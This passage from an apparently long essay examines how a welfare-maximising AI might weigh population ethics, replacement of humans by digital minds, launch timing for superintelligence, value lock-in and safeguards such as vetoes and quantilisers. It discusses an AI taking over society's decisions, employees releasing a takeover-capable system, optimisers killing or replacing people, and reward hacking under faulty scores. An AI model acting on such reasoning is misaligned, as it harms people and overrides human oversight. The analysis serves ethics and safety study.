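| A | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 120 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

B has the highest total and C the highest average. If the optimiser moves from A to B, each of the original ten people loses 5, but the thirty newcomers have 90 units between them, so W rises by 40. If it moves from A to C, five of the original ten die and the other five gain 2 each.

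### Total, average and person-affecting views

On the total view, B is the best of the three worlds. The main argument for this view is that a good life is good for the person who lives it, so adding a good life to a world, without changing anything else, adds to what matters. The view also explains why human extinction would be worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

Derek Parfit drew out its most notorious implication, which he called the repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total. For instance, 8,001 people at a level of 0.01 have slightly more total welfare than the ten people in A.

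Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that ordinary lives may not be far above the level of "barely worth living", and that people who recoil from the conclusion are probably imagining lives of misery, which would count below zero. Another argument for it proceeds in small steps. The first step adds to A thirty people at a level of 1, who are glad to be alive and harm nobody. The second lowers the original ten and raises the newcomers so that everyone is at 3, which increases both equality and the total, and produces B. Anyone who thinks the first step does no harm and the second is an improvement will find it hard to call B worse than A, and further steps of the same kind lead to the repugnant conclusion.

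The average view ranks C first. John Harsanyi's work suggests one defence: someone with an equal chance of being anybody in a society would want the highest average. But adding a person at 7 to world A would lower the average, even if she loved her life and affected nobody else. And if everyone lived in torment at −10, adding people at −9 would count as an improvement.

Person-affecting views hold that an improvement has to be better for somebody, and that nobody misses out by never being conceived. Jan Narveson contrasted "making people happy" with "making happy people". On these views the move from A to B is a loss, because ten people are worse off and the newcomers' existence doesn't make up for it.

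*Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) distinguishes strong and weak person-affecting views with an example from Parfit. If the present generation conserves its resources, it and the next generation each have a welfare of 100. If it exploits them, it has 110, but the next generation is made up of different people, who have only 50. On a strong person-affecting view, exploiting is no worse than conserving, because the people at 50 would otherwise not have existed. A weak view treats effects on particular people as one consideration among several, so it can still favour conserving.

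The strong view would give an optimiser very little guidance. Almost any large policy changes when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. If worlds with different people can't be ranked, nearly every plan with long-term effects goes unranked, much as it would if only Pareto improvements counted. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* challenges the weaker versions too, and concludes that, all else equal, we must create people who would have good lives.

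### How many people would a maximiser choose?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply these views to an AI that has taken over society's main decisions and cares only about human welfare. They call the total objective Benthamite and the average one Millian, after Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Leaving out discounting and the risk of extinction, both are cases of

score = Nᵛ · u

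where N is the number of people, u is the welfare of each, and v is a number between 0 and 1. The Benthamite case has a v of 1 and the Millian case a v of 0.

According to Growiec and Prettner, a Benthamite AI with control over population size would produce the repugnant conclusion, with as many people as possible living lives barely worth living. A Millian AI would keep numbers low, by means that could range from birth control to killing. In the three-worlds example, intermediate values of v avoid both extremes, and the original world A scores highest for any v between about 0.32 and 0.71. But there is no obvious reason to choose one of these values over another, and Growiec and Prettner point out that whatever moral values the AI used would differ from those of many people.

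The paper's Benthamite prediction is too strong if resources are limited. Suppose an automated economy produces 100 units of consumption however many people there are. Each person needs 1 unit to survive, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, one of the formulas the paper uses. If N people share equally, total welfare is W = N · ln(100/N).

| People | Consumption of each | Welfare of each | W |
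|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

Total welfare peaks at about 37 people, who each consume 2.7 times what they need to survive. After that, each new person reduces the others' welfare by more than their own life adds. This world is poorer and more crowded than the one in the first row, but its people live well above the level at which life stops being worth living. The repugnant conclusion compares possible worlds, and a maximiser with a fixed stock of resources may have no reason to expand the population until lives are barely worth living.

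### Replacing people with happier ones

The total doesn't depend on whose welfare it contains. If an optimiser could kill the ten people in A and replace them with ten others at a level of 9, W would rise from 80 to 90. Critics of the total view regard this as a decisive objection. The example assumes a limit on numbers, because if there were room for all twenty people, the total would be 170 and killing anyone would lower it.

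One reply is that replacing people also reduces welfare, and this loss can exceed the gain. Suppose the optimiser replaces only one person, for a gain of 1. If grief and fear lower the welfare of each of the other nine by 0.2, the total falls by 0.8. Raising and educating a newcomer also takes resources that could have helped others. This reply works against small gains, but a newcomer at a level of 20 would outweigh the loss, and an optimiser that could kill secretly would avoid much of it.

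If people have a right not to be killed, nobody may kill them to increase the total, however large the increase. Designers could build in this constraint by having the optimiser maximise W only over plans that don't involve killing. Person-affecting views also condemn the killing, because those killed lose the rest of their lives.

But an optimiser could replace humanity without killing anyone. It could let today's people live out their lives and, as they died, give the resources to some other kind of being. Hong is concerned with replacement in this wider sense, and discusses a 2020 proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that digital minds might become "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. Such minds would be real versions of the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism.

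Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing one human with ten such minds raises total and average welfare. Repeating the step until no humans are left gives the best world, provided that "better than" is transitive (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z).

Giving priority to the worse off doesn't change the answer. Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who have less, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare levels. If the human has a welfare of 100 and the ten digital minds have 10,000 each, the human contributes 10 to the prioritarian sum and the digital minds together contribute 1,000. Even if welfare above the human maximum didn't count, ten lives at the maximum would still outweigh one. Critical-level views, on which a life adds value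 only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, also favour replacement unless the threshold is above even the digital minds' welfare. With a threshold that high, human lives would count as bad and the theory would favour extinction.

Of the theories Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views avoid the conclusion that a world of digital minds would be better than the human one, and they avoid it by leaving the two worlds unranked. The worlds can't be equally good on these views, because then making one digital mind even happier would make the digital world better than the human one, although nobody would be better off in it than in the human world. So these views don't imply that replacing humanity would be a loss.

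Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, treats the welfare of a group as mattering in addition to the welfare of its members, and gives priority to groups that are worse off. One motivating case is a choice between a nature reserve, where 100 polar bears would each have 5 units of welfare a year, and a shopping centre that would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each but wipe out the bears. The shopping centre produces 1,000 units against the reserve's 500, yet many people think building it would be wrong. If the bears matter as a group, humanity might too, in which case a world with only digital minds would be worse than one with both humans and digital minds.

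Humanity's share would depend on the strength of the priority. Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of welfare if humans use it and 1,000 if digital minds do. If the score is the square root of one group's total welfare plus the square root of the other's, the highest-scoring plan gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half. Such theories also need a rule for what counts as a group. With square roots, reclassifying the digital minds as four equal groups would double their contribution to the score without changing anybody's life.

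Hong's argument is for people who judge outcomes only by welfare, since they would otherwise have no reason to object to humanity's replacement. People who think that rights forbid replacement, or that existing things deserve protection for their own sake, don't need the argument, and Hong doesn't claim that it is the best defence of humanity. The paper also assumes that digital minds would certainly have welfare, but nobody knows whether they would.

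### Does it help to count only humans?

An optimiser that maximised total *human* welfare would have no reason to create digital minds except as tools. Counting only human welfare therefore prevents the replacement that troubles Hong, but the optimiser could still favour happier humans over existing ones. It also requires a definition of "human". If genetically altered people or computer copies of human brains counted as human, most of the problem would return.

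Counting only human welfare also leaves animals unprotected. If a change gave one person a slightly better meal and tormented a million pigs, human W would go up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of what happens to goods that a score omits also applies to animal welfare. An optimiser might spare some animals because people like them, but it would have no such reason to spare the ones nobody sees.

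Defenders of impartial concern argue that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, so species is no better a reason for ignoring it than race or sex. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that this principle has become dangerous. It claims that many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians or lean that way. It argues that if AI systems could feel enormous pleasure, these people might accept a serious risk of human extinction to fill the universe with such systems.

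In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarian employees who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much welfare might then release a system capable of taking over. AI Frontiers calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the American government may eventually need to block it.

The evidence for this charge is mixed. The essay shows that people with ties to effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarian thought, hold senior positions at several AI companies. It concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with humans dying out because AI will be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and someone could hold this view without being a utilitarian.

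A defender of impartial concern can best reply that counting everyone's welfare gives strong reasons to protect humanity. If the machines that replaced people turned out to feel nothing, total welfare would be zero, and nobody could undo the mistake. Keeping humanity alive would guard against this and take few resources. AI Frontiers itself describes a compromise from Bostrom and Shulman's paper in which humans keep 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest. On a cosmic scale, that share could far exceed everything people have now, and setting it aside would barely reduce total welfare.

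This answer is convincing while people remain uncertain about machine consciousness. It weakens if they become confident that the machines are happy, and it offers no protection if humans and digital minds cannot both survive. A defender can then appeal to rights or democratic consent, but those would be limits on maximising the total.

AI Frontiers recommends "Eigenism", the view that we should each care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This fits how parents treat their children. It would be an awkward rule for a system that serves the public, because adding up everyone's concern for others would give the least weight to people with few connections.

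### An estimate for people now alive

A narrower approach counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026) uses this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to ask when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people. He says that future generations and digital minds, which the paper leaves out, would also matter to an overall judgement.

The simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

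(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends almost entirely on radical life extension. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

The choice is less stark if people can wait while researchers make the system safer. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay for several initial risks and rates of progress.

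| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In the second row, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life. Averaged across the whole population, that is also a loss of about 2 percentage points.

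Other assumptions make the answer more cautious. If people discount future years by 3% a year and the technology isn't getting safer, an initial risk of 50% is enough to make never launching the best choice. Bostrom also considers models in which safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. Old and sick people would generally benefit from an earlier launch than young and healthy people would, so prioritising the worse off tends to bring the launch forward.

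Life expectancy is an average, so it can hide the kind of trade-off that makes people object to maximising a sum. If a treatment gave 3% of people another 1,400 years and killed everyone else today, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The treatment would pass the simple test, yet hardly anyone would approve of it. The later models can give less weight to an extra year for someone who already has many, but they still let centuries of extra life for some people outweigh the deaths of others.

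Bostrom acknowledges that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. In one scenario with an initial risk of 95%, reducing ordinary mortality to the level expected after a successful launch lengthens the best pause from about 6 years to 25. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and the case for haste depends on it being unlikely.

The mathematician Haggstrom's strongest objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Living people care about what happens after they die, but Bostrom considers their concern for others only when those others are already alive. Including future generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years and faced no other threat. A year's delay would then lose at most a ten-thousandth of that future. If the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting would be worthwhile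 until it reached about 0.1%, which would take 59 years from a starting risk of 50%, compared with 9.4 years in the table. Bostrom notes that his own earlier work found that, on an impersonal view, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

Growiec and Prettner also reach a more cautious conclusion. In their main model, a planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction and might prefer not to build such an AI if some risk remained. They measure the AI's benefit as higher consumption, which adds less and less to welfare as people get richer. Bostrom measures it mainly in extra years of life, which lose their value much more slowly in his models.

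Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could backfire. Haggstrom thinks such caveats make it too easy to disown a reckless conclusion. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. An optimiser of W would have no reason to seek that agreement unless going ahead without it lowered people's welfare.

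## Would loyalty to human values freeze the world as it is?

Designers who didn't want an optimiser to override people could make it loyal to human values instead of having it maximise W. A sceptic can object that such a system would be either oppressive or useless. If it enforced the values most people hold today, moral progress would stop. A system that had enforced the prevailing views of 1700 might still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. If it served better values that people might hold one day, it would have to impose them on people who reject them. And it would do nothing if it waited for people to reach those values unaided.

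Having the system take orders doesn't obviously help. People might ask for things whose consequences they can't foresee, and a system that could foresee them might refuse nearly every request.

A system that served only today's values would still have a great deal to change, because the world falls far short of those values. Parents already want their children to survive, for example, yet many children still die of malaria. Total human welfare (W) could rise far above the default path before anyone had to settle a moral dispute.

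Values and technology are hard to separate, because inventions change how people live and therefore what they want. A system that kept values fixed would have to suppress some inventions too. But loyalty to present values doesn't require keeping them fixed, because many people hope their grandchildren will know more and behave better than they do. That hope is partly why stagnation sounds bad, and a loyal system would have to serve it too. But hopes about the future are easy to postpone. The system could favour progress in general and still find, every year, that most people opposed each particular change.

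There is also little reason to insist on the values people would reach unaided. A society's values depend on its history, and unaided history includes wars, epidemics and scarcity. People who lived longer and had less to fight over might arrive at different values, which could well be better. But if different histories lead to different values, and the people who hold each set approve of it, the optimiser needs some way to choose among them.

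### When the optimiser can change what people want

Suppose Ana farms her family's land and the optimiser can arrange four futures for her. She could stay on the farm, or move to a city she would dislike at first and later love. The optimiser could also persuade her to join a strict sect whose rules she would come to endorse completely, or give her a daily drug that lifts her mood and dulls her interest in everything else. The table gives each future a score out of 10 on each of four standards. Informed preferences are those she would have if she knew what each life was like.

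| Future | Preferences she has now | Preferences she would have later | Informed preferences | Experienced happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| City | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Sect | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Drug | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Each standard recommends a different future. Ana's present preferences favour the farm, but if people always had to follow the preferences they started with, nobody could outgrow a childhood ambition. Her later preferences favour the sect, because the easiest way to satisfy people is to make them want what they are going to get. The scores in the later-preferences column are also hard to compare, since each comes from a different version of Ana and they may not share a unit.

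Informed preferences seem the most reasonable guide, and by that standard the city is best. But Ana might have to live in the sect to know what it was like, and living there would change how she judged the farm. Using happiness as the guide avoids the problem of shifting preferences, but by that standard the drug is best, much as constant brain stimulation was.

The effect of the change in Ana's preferences on W therefore depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is happiness, the change affects W only through how she feels. If welfare is getting what one wants, W has no definite value until someone decides which of her wants count.

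A cautious designer might allow only changes that Ana would approve of both before and after. This rule is like the Pareto standard, with two versions of Ana instead of two people, and it would leave her on the farm. If the designer applied it to everything, the result would be close to the freeze the sceptic predicts. But the rule would still allow many changes. For example, if Ana had a painful knee, curing it would be an improvement by all four standards.

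### The case for keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even if something more valuable could replace it. One reason is that people can value a particular thing, such as an old college, for itself and not just for the amount of value in it. A second is that they can value it because of its connection to them. A third is that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

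Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ the extra weight x has because it exists, then replacement is justified only if

y − x > Δ

Suppose a village library has a value of 10 and a Δ of 3. The village should replace it with a library worth 14, but not with one worth 12. Cohen accepted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", since the village gives up 2 units of value by refusing the library worth 12.

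The bias would matter most for an optimiser that could replace people. In the earlier case, where the optimiser could exchange ten people for ten slightly happier ones, Cohen's view gives a reason to keep the original ten that doesn't depend on rights. But the view doesn't support keeping the world as it is. It protects only what is valuable, so it gives no reason to keep malaria, and a large enough gain overrides it.

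Bader raises several difficulties. If the village builds the library worth 12 anyway, the new building now exists and has its own Δ, say 3. The villagers should regret the plan beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, much as Ana would with the city. They would also be stuck with their mistake. They should have chosen the library worth 14, but replacing the new building with it would now gain only 2, which is less than the Δ of 3.

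If existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things might deserve extra hostility, and a series of apparent improvements could then make everyone miserable. Suppose a bad institution has a value of −5 but counts as −7 because it already exists. Replacing it with a new institution worth −6 would seem to be an improvement. Once the new one existed, it would count as −8, so replacing it with one worth −7 would seem better still.

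*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases the bias on people's attachments instead. People suffer when they lose things they are attached to, and those who never stop looking for improvements may be less happy than those who are content. An optimiser of W can account for both without a special principle, because pain and contentment affect welfare. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) similarly argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. On either account, existing things matter, but it can still be right to replace them with something better.

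### Testing for status quo bias

People may also resist change simply because they are used to the status quo. *The reversal test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this. Its main case is a safe and affordable technology for increasing intelligence, but the test applies to anything that can go up or down, such as lifespan.

Suppose people live to 80 on average, and someone objects to a treatment that would raise the average to 120. We can then ask whether lowering it to 60 would be good. If the objector says no, they are claiming that a change in either direction would make things worse, so 80 must be at or near a local optimum. Most possible values are not local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. The objector should therefore explain why it is, and if they can't, status quo bias becomes a likely reason for their view.

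An objector can sometimes give a reason for opposing a change. Longer lives might let dictators rule for centuries, or the treatment might have serious risks. Bostrom and Ord suggested a further test for cases where people object to the drawbacks or risks of changing. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence for as long as it remains there. A safe therapy would permanently raise intelligence by exactly enough to cancel the damage, and most people would presumably accept it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than people are today unless they undo the therapy. If they wouldn't undo it, they apparently think higher intelligence is better, and it is hard to see why they should refuse to reach the same level directly.

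Using the test, Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong for anyone who judges by consequences. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. Cohen's view also seems to provide an answer. A conservative of his kind can oppose change in both directions without claiming that the present level is best, because the change itself destroys something they value. But they would have to say what it destroys and why the gain doesn't outweigh the loss.

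The test works less well on values themselves. People's approval of their present values is no evidence that an optimiser should preserve them. Someone who thinks people today care about animals to exactly the right degree could say that any other level seems wrong to them, but a person from 1700 could have defended the attitudes of 1700 in the same way.

### Extrapolated volition and the long reflection

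In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. This applies the idea of informed preferences to all of humanity at once. It avoids freezing the world as it is, because the AI would not treat today's opinions as final.

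Following people's extrapolated volition could still mean imposing values on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares persuading people with explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince them now. Many people would also see no reason to take advice from their idealised self, because they would regard that self as a stranger.

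Toby Ord and William MacAskill have instead promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a good future would be. People would do the reflecting themselves, so the results would be less alien to them. MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still tell that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, a society could pursue material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war before it settles its ultimate aims.

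MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, noting that past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that approach has much in its favour but gives little help with choices such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make it safer.

A system that steered towards viatopia would raise W considerably if it provided the abundance and safety on MacAskill's list. But the list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, so some things would still be fixed. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill compared this to the American constitutional convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open. The process still influences the outcomes, so people who thought it favoured their opponents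 would have reason to object, even if every policy remained open to debate.

### Increasing people's power to pursue their goals

An optimiser might avoid the question of whose preferences to serve by leaving people able to pursue many different ones. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective of this kind. The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone currently wants, since preferences change and are hard to identify. It estimates how likely each person would be to achieve each of many possible goals if they tried, and then calculates that person's power:

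P = log₂(p₁^ζ + p₂^ζ + …)

Each p is the probability of achieving one goal, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable options. If Ana can choose between two goals and is certain to achieve whichever she chooses, P is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she instead has to choose between two coin tosses, there are four possible results, and she can get each one with probability 1/2 by choosing that toss. If ζ is 2, P is then log₂(4 · (1/2)²), or 0 bits.

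To combine people's power at any one moment, the AI adds up −2^(−P) for everyone, where P is a person's power in bits. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If Ana falls to 0 bits, her term alone is −1, so the total is below −1 however much power Ben gains. The AI would therefore never take away Ana's last choice between two options to give more power to someone who already has at least 1 bit. The formula also protects against utility monsters, since nobody's chance of achieving a goal can exceed 1.

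This objective gives the AI no reason to put Ana in the sect. Making her want less wouldn't raise her score, because the score depends on what she could achieve, not what she wants. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to obey instructions and avoid irreversible changes. They suggest that the objective might be both beneficial and safer than maximising utility directly.

But having more power doesn't always make people better off. Someone in constant pain could have many options and still be miserable, and someone happily married might have given up many options without regret. An AI with this objective would often raise W by reducing illness and poverty, because they restrict what people can do. It would have no direct reason, though, to relieve suffering that left people's options unchanged. The score also depends on which possible goals the designers include and how finely they divide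 them.

### Would people agree after reflection?

Extrapolated volition would work best if people's values converged as they reflected. Forethought doubts that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even under good conditions. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth, but that agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Its essay compares people with similar values to two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

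The reasons for doubt depend partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, even people who agree on a theory may disagree about its details. Two hedonists could agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best. Deciding how to reflect involves similar choices, such as how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

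Greater wealth might make people more generous, because each extra luxury adds less to their own lives. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, which Forethought estimates is about 6% of what their wealth could earn.

The essay presents trade between people with different values as more promising. Suppose most people want a comfortable world like our own without its problems, and a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups may also find goods that satisfy both, such as a society of very happy and very wise beings. Trade works less well between groups that want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. For example, two religions that each want the whole universe devoted to worshipping their own god would have little to exchange.

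People who can make deals can also make threats. If Ben cares about animals and Ana doesn't, she could threaten to torture thousands of them unless he pays her. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Trade also requires many groups to have power, because if nobody powerful holds a view, nobody can bargain for it. *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that widespread agreement on the right values is unlikely, and that partial agreement combined with trade is a more realistic, though still uncertain, route to a near-best future.

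Like *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay compares the future with the best possible future, so the doubts it raises are weak evidence that an optimiser couldn't improve on the present. Forethought accepts that even a world driven by self-interest could become "staggeringly better" than today's.

### Early choices that could last

An optimiser might start with people's present values, intending to revise them later, and find that nobody could. *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it possible to build very long-lived institutions with a wide variety of goals. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes one way this could happen, in which a dominant government trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control of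 the police and army, and stores copies in many places. The government can then reload the first version whenever it wants to check whether the enforcers have drifted from their original goals.

Other causes of change might disappear too. Rulers now die, and children grow up with different values from their parents. But rulers who didn't age could stay in power, and people might be able to design their successors or fix their own beliefs permanently. Even a government that was secure for only 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

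He doesn't claim certainty, but he thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. He estimates that events this century will remove roughly a third of the expected variation in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate rests on his judgement, and assumes that AGI may well arrive soon and speed up technological change enormously.

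*Persistent Path-Dependence* also shows how badly the standard of later preferences could fail. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI would not need to terrorise the population, because the regime could design people who sincerely supported it. If W measured only how far people got what they wanted, it might be very high, although almost nobody alive before the regime would have chosen this outcome.

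Refusing to make anything permanent also has risks. MacAskill points out that a supporter of liberal democracy might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist takeover, while a fascist would have the same worry about democracy. Each group would then have a reason to make its own values permanent first, before people could find out whether they would still hold those values after reflection.

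## Can an improvement over the status quo be guaranteed?

People who disagree about values, or about how to measure welfare, might still accept an optimiser if they could be sure it wouldn't make things worse. The simplest rule for this gives a veto to anyone who would lose from a change.

### Vetoes, votes and compensation

If anyone who would lose from a change can veto it, only Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off, can pass. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 1% chance of losing from a change. The chance that nobody loses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the change would almost always be blocked. With ten people the chance is about 90%, so a veto is more practical for a family than for a country.

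The result depends on the risks being independent. If the only danger were a single accident that would hurt everybody, there would be a 99% chance that nobody lost. The timing of the decision also matters. Suppose winners gain 1 unit of welfare and losers lose 10. Before anyone knows who will lose, each person has an expected gain of 0.89, so all 1,000 might agree, though about ten would later wish they had used their veto.

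Other rules give up less. Suppose an optimiser that measures welfare correctly can carry out one of three plans in a town of 1,000 people:

- A reservoir adds 5 units to each of 900 people and takes 20 from each of the other 100.
- Moving the clinic adds 5 to each of 400 people and takes 1 from each of the other 600.
- Repairing the water pipes adds 0.5 to everyone.

Suppose also that the winners must give up 1.5 units for the losers to receive 1. For each rule, the table shows the allowed plan with the highest W.

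| Rule | Plan | Change in W | Largest loss to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Reservoir | +2,500 | 20 |
| A majority must gain | Reservoir | +2,500 | 20 |
| Winners must compensate losers in full | Reservoir, with payments | +1,500 | 0 |
| Nobody may lose more than 5 | Clinic | +1,400 | 1 |
| Every loser has a veto, without payments | Pipes | +500 | 0 |

Compensation works well here, but it requires knowing how much each person would lose. If the 100 losers each claimed a loss of more than 30, paying them would cost more than the reservoir was worth to everyone else. Clarke's payment rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't compensate losers.

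Requiring majority approval would not protect the 100 people who lose 20 each, and it would block the clinic. But it lets voters use their own knowledge, so they might reject a plan that scored highly only because the optimiser's measure was wrong.

A limit on individual losses protects people from the worst outcomes while still allowing many changes. But small losses can add up. If ten permitted plans each took 4 units from the same person, she would lose 40, so the limit should apply to her total loss compared with the default path. When any of these rules blocks a plan, people are left on the default path, which offers them little protection if conditions on that path are getting worse, as they were with the silting well.

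### Quantilisers

Computer scientists have proposed technical rules for cases where the objective may be wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which optimises only to a limited degree. To illustrate the problem the quantiliser addresses, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

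A quantiliser needs a score, a fraction q and a collection of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human officials might propose. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. If hidden harm is any damage that the score misses, then

expected hidden harm ≤ (1/q) · (average hidden harm of ordinary actions)

This holds because choosing at random from the top fraction q makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as before.

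Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and one has a hidden flaw that would reduce welfare by 1,000 units. The average hidden harm across the plans is 0.1. With a q of 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. Even if the flawed plan is among them, the chance of picking it is 1%, so the expected harm is 10, or 100 times the average. If the flawed plan had the highest score, a maximiser would choose it and reduce welfare by 1,000.

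But an expected harm of 10 may still outweigh the benefits. Suppose the plans' visible benefits follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average outcome the quantiliser can guarantee.

| q | Average visible benefit | Highest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary choice) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | +0.60 |
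| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

With a q of 0.2, the system is guaranteed to improve on ordinary choice, but with a q of 0.01 there is no useful guarantee. To choose q well, designers need to estimate how much hidden harm ordinary plans do, which is difficult when nobody has noticed the harm.

The method is also unlikely to choose the best plans if they are rare. If one ordinary plan in a million would end malaria, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

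*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent in a world where some situations report a false reward. The agent spreads its time over all the situations that report at least a certain reward. If 1,000 situations report at least 0.9, and 100 of them are really worth 0, the agent still averages at least 0.81. An agent that sought the highest report might settle in one of the 100 and get nothing. The guarantee weakens if good situations are rare, because a larger share of the high reports are then false.

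"Ordinary actions" are a poor starting point for a system that acts on a whole society, because governments sometimes start wars and the bound allows the quantiliser to do so 1/q times as often. Designers also can't offset harms against benefits when they calculate the ordinary level of harm. If half of all policies had hidden long-run benefits of 100 and the other half had hidden harms of 100, the average effect would be zero, but the average harm would be 50 and the bound with a q of 0.01 would be 5,000. If the system quantilises each decision separately with the same q, two decisions can make a disastrous sequence 10,000 times as likely as it would ordinarily be. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this, but then the system can't respond to surprises.

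### A test of softer selection

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related way of relying less on the top score. A simulated robot attempted 60 tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without breaking safety rules. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a deliberately faulty simulator scored them.

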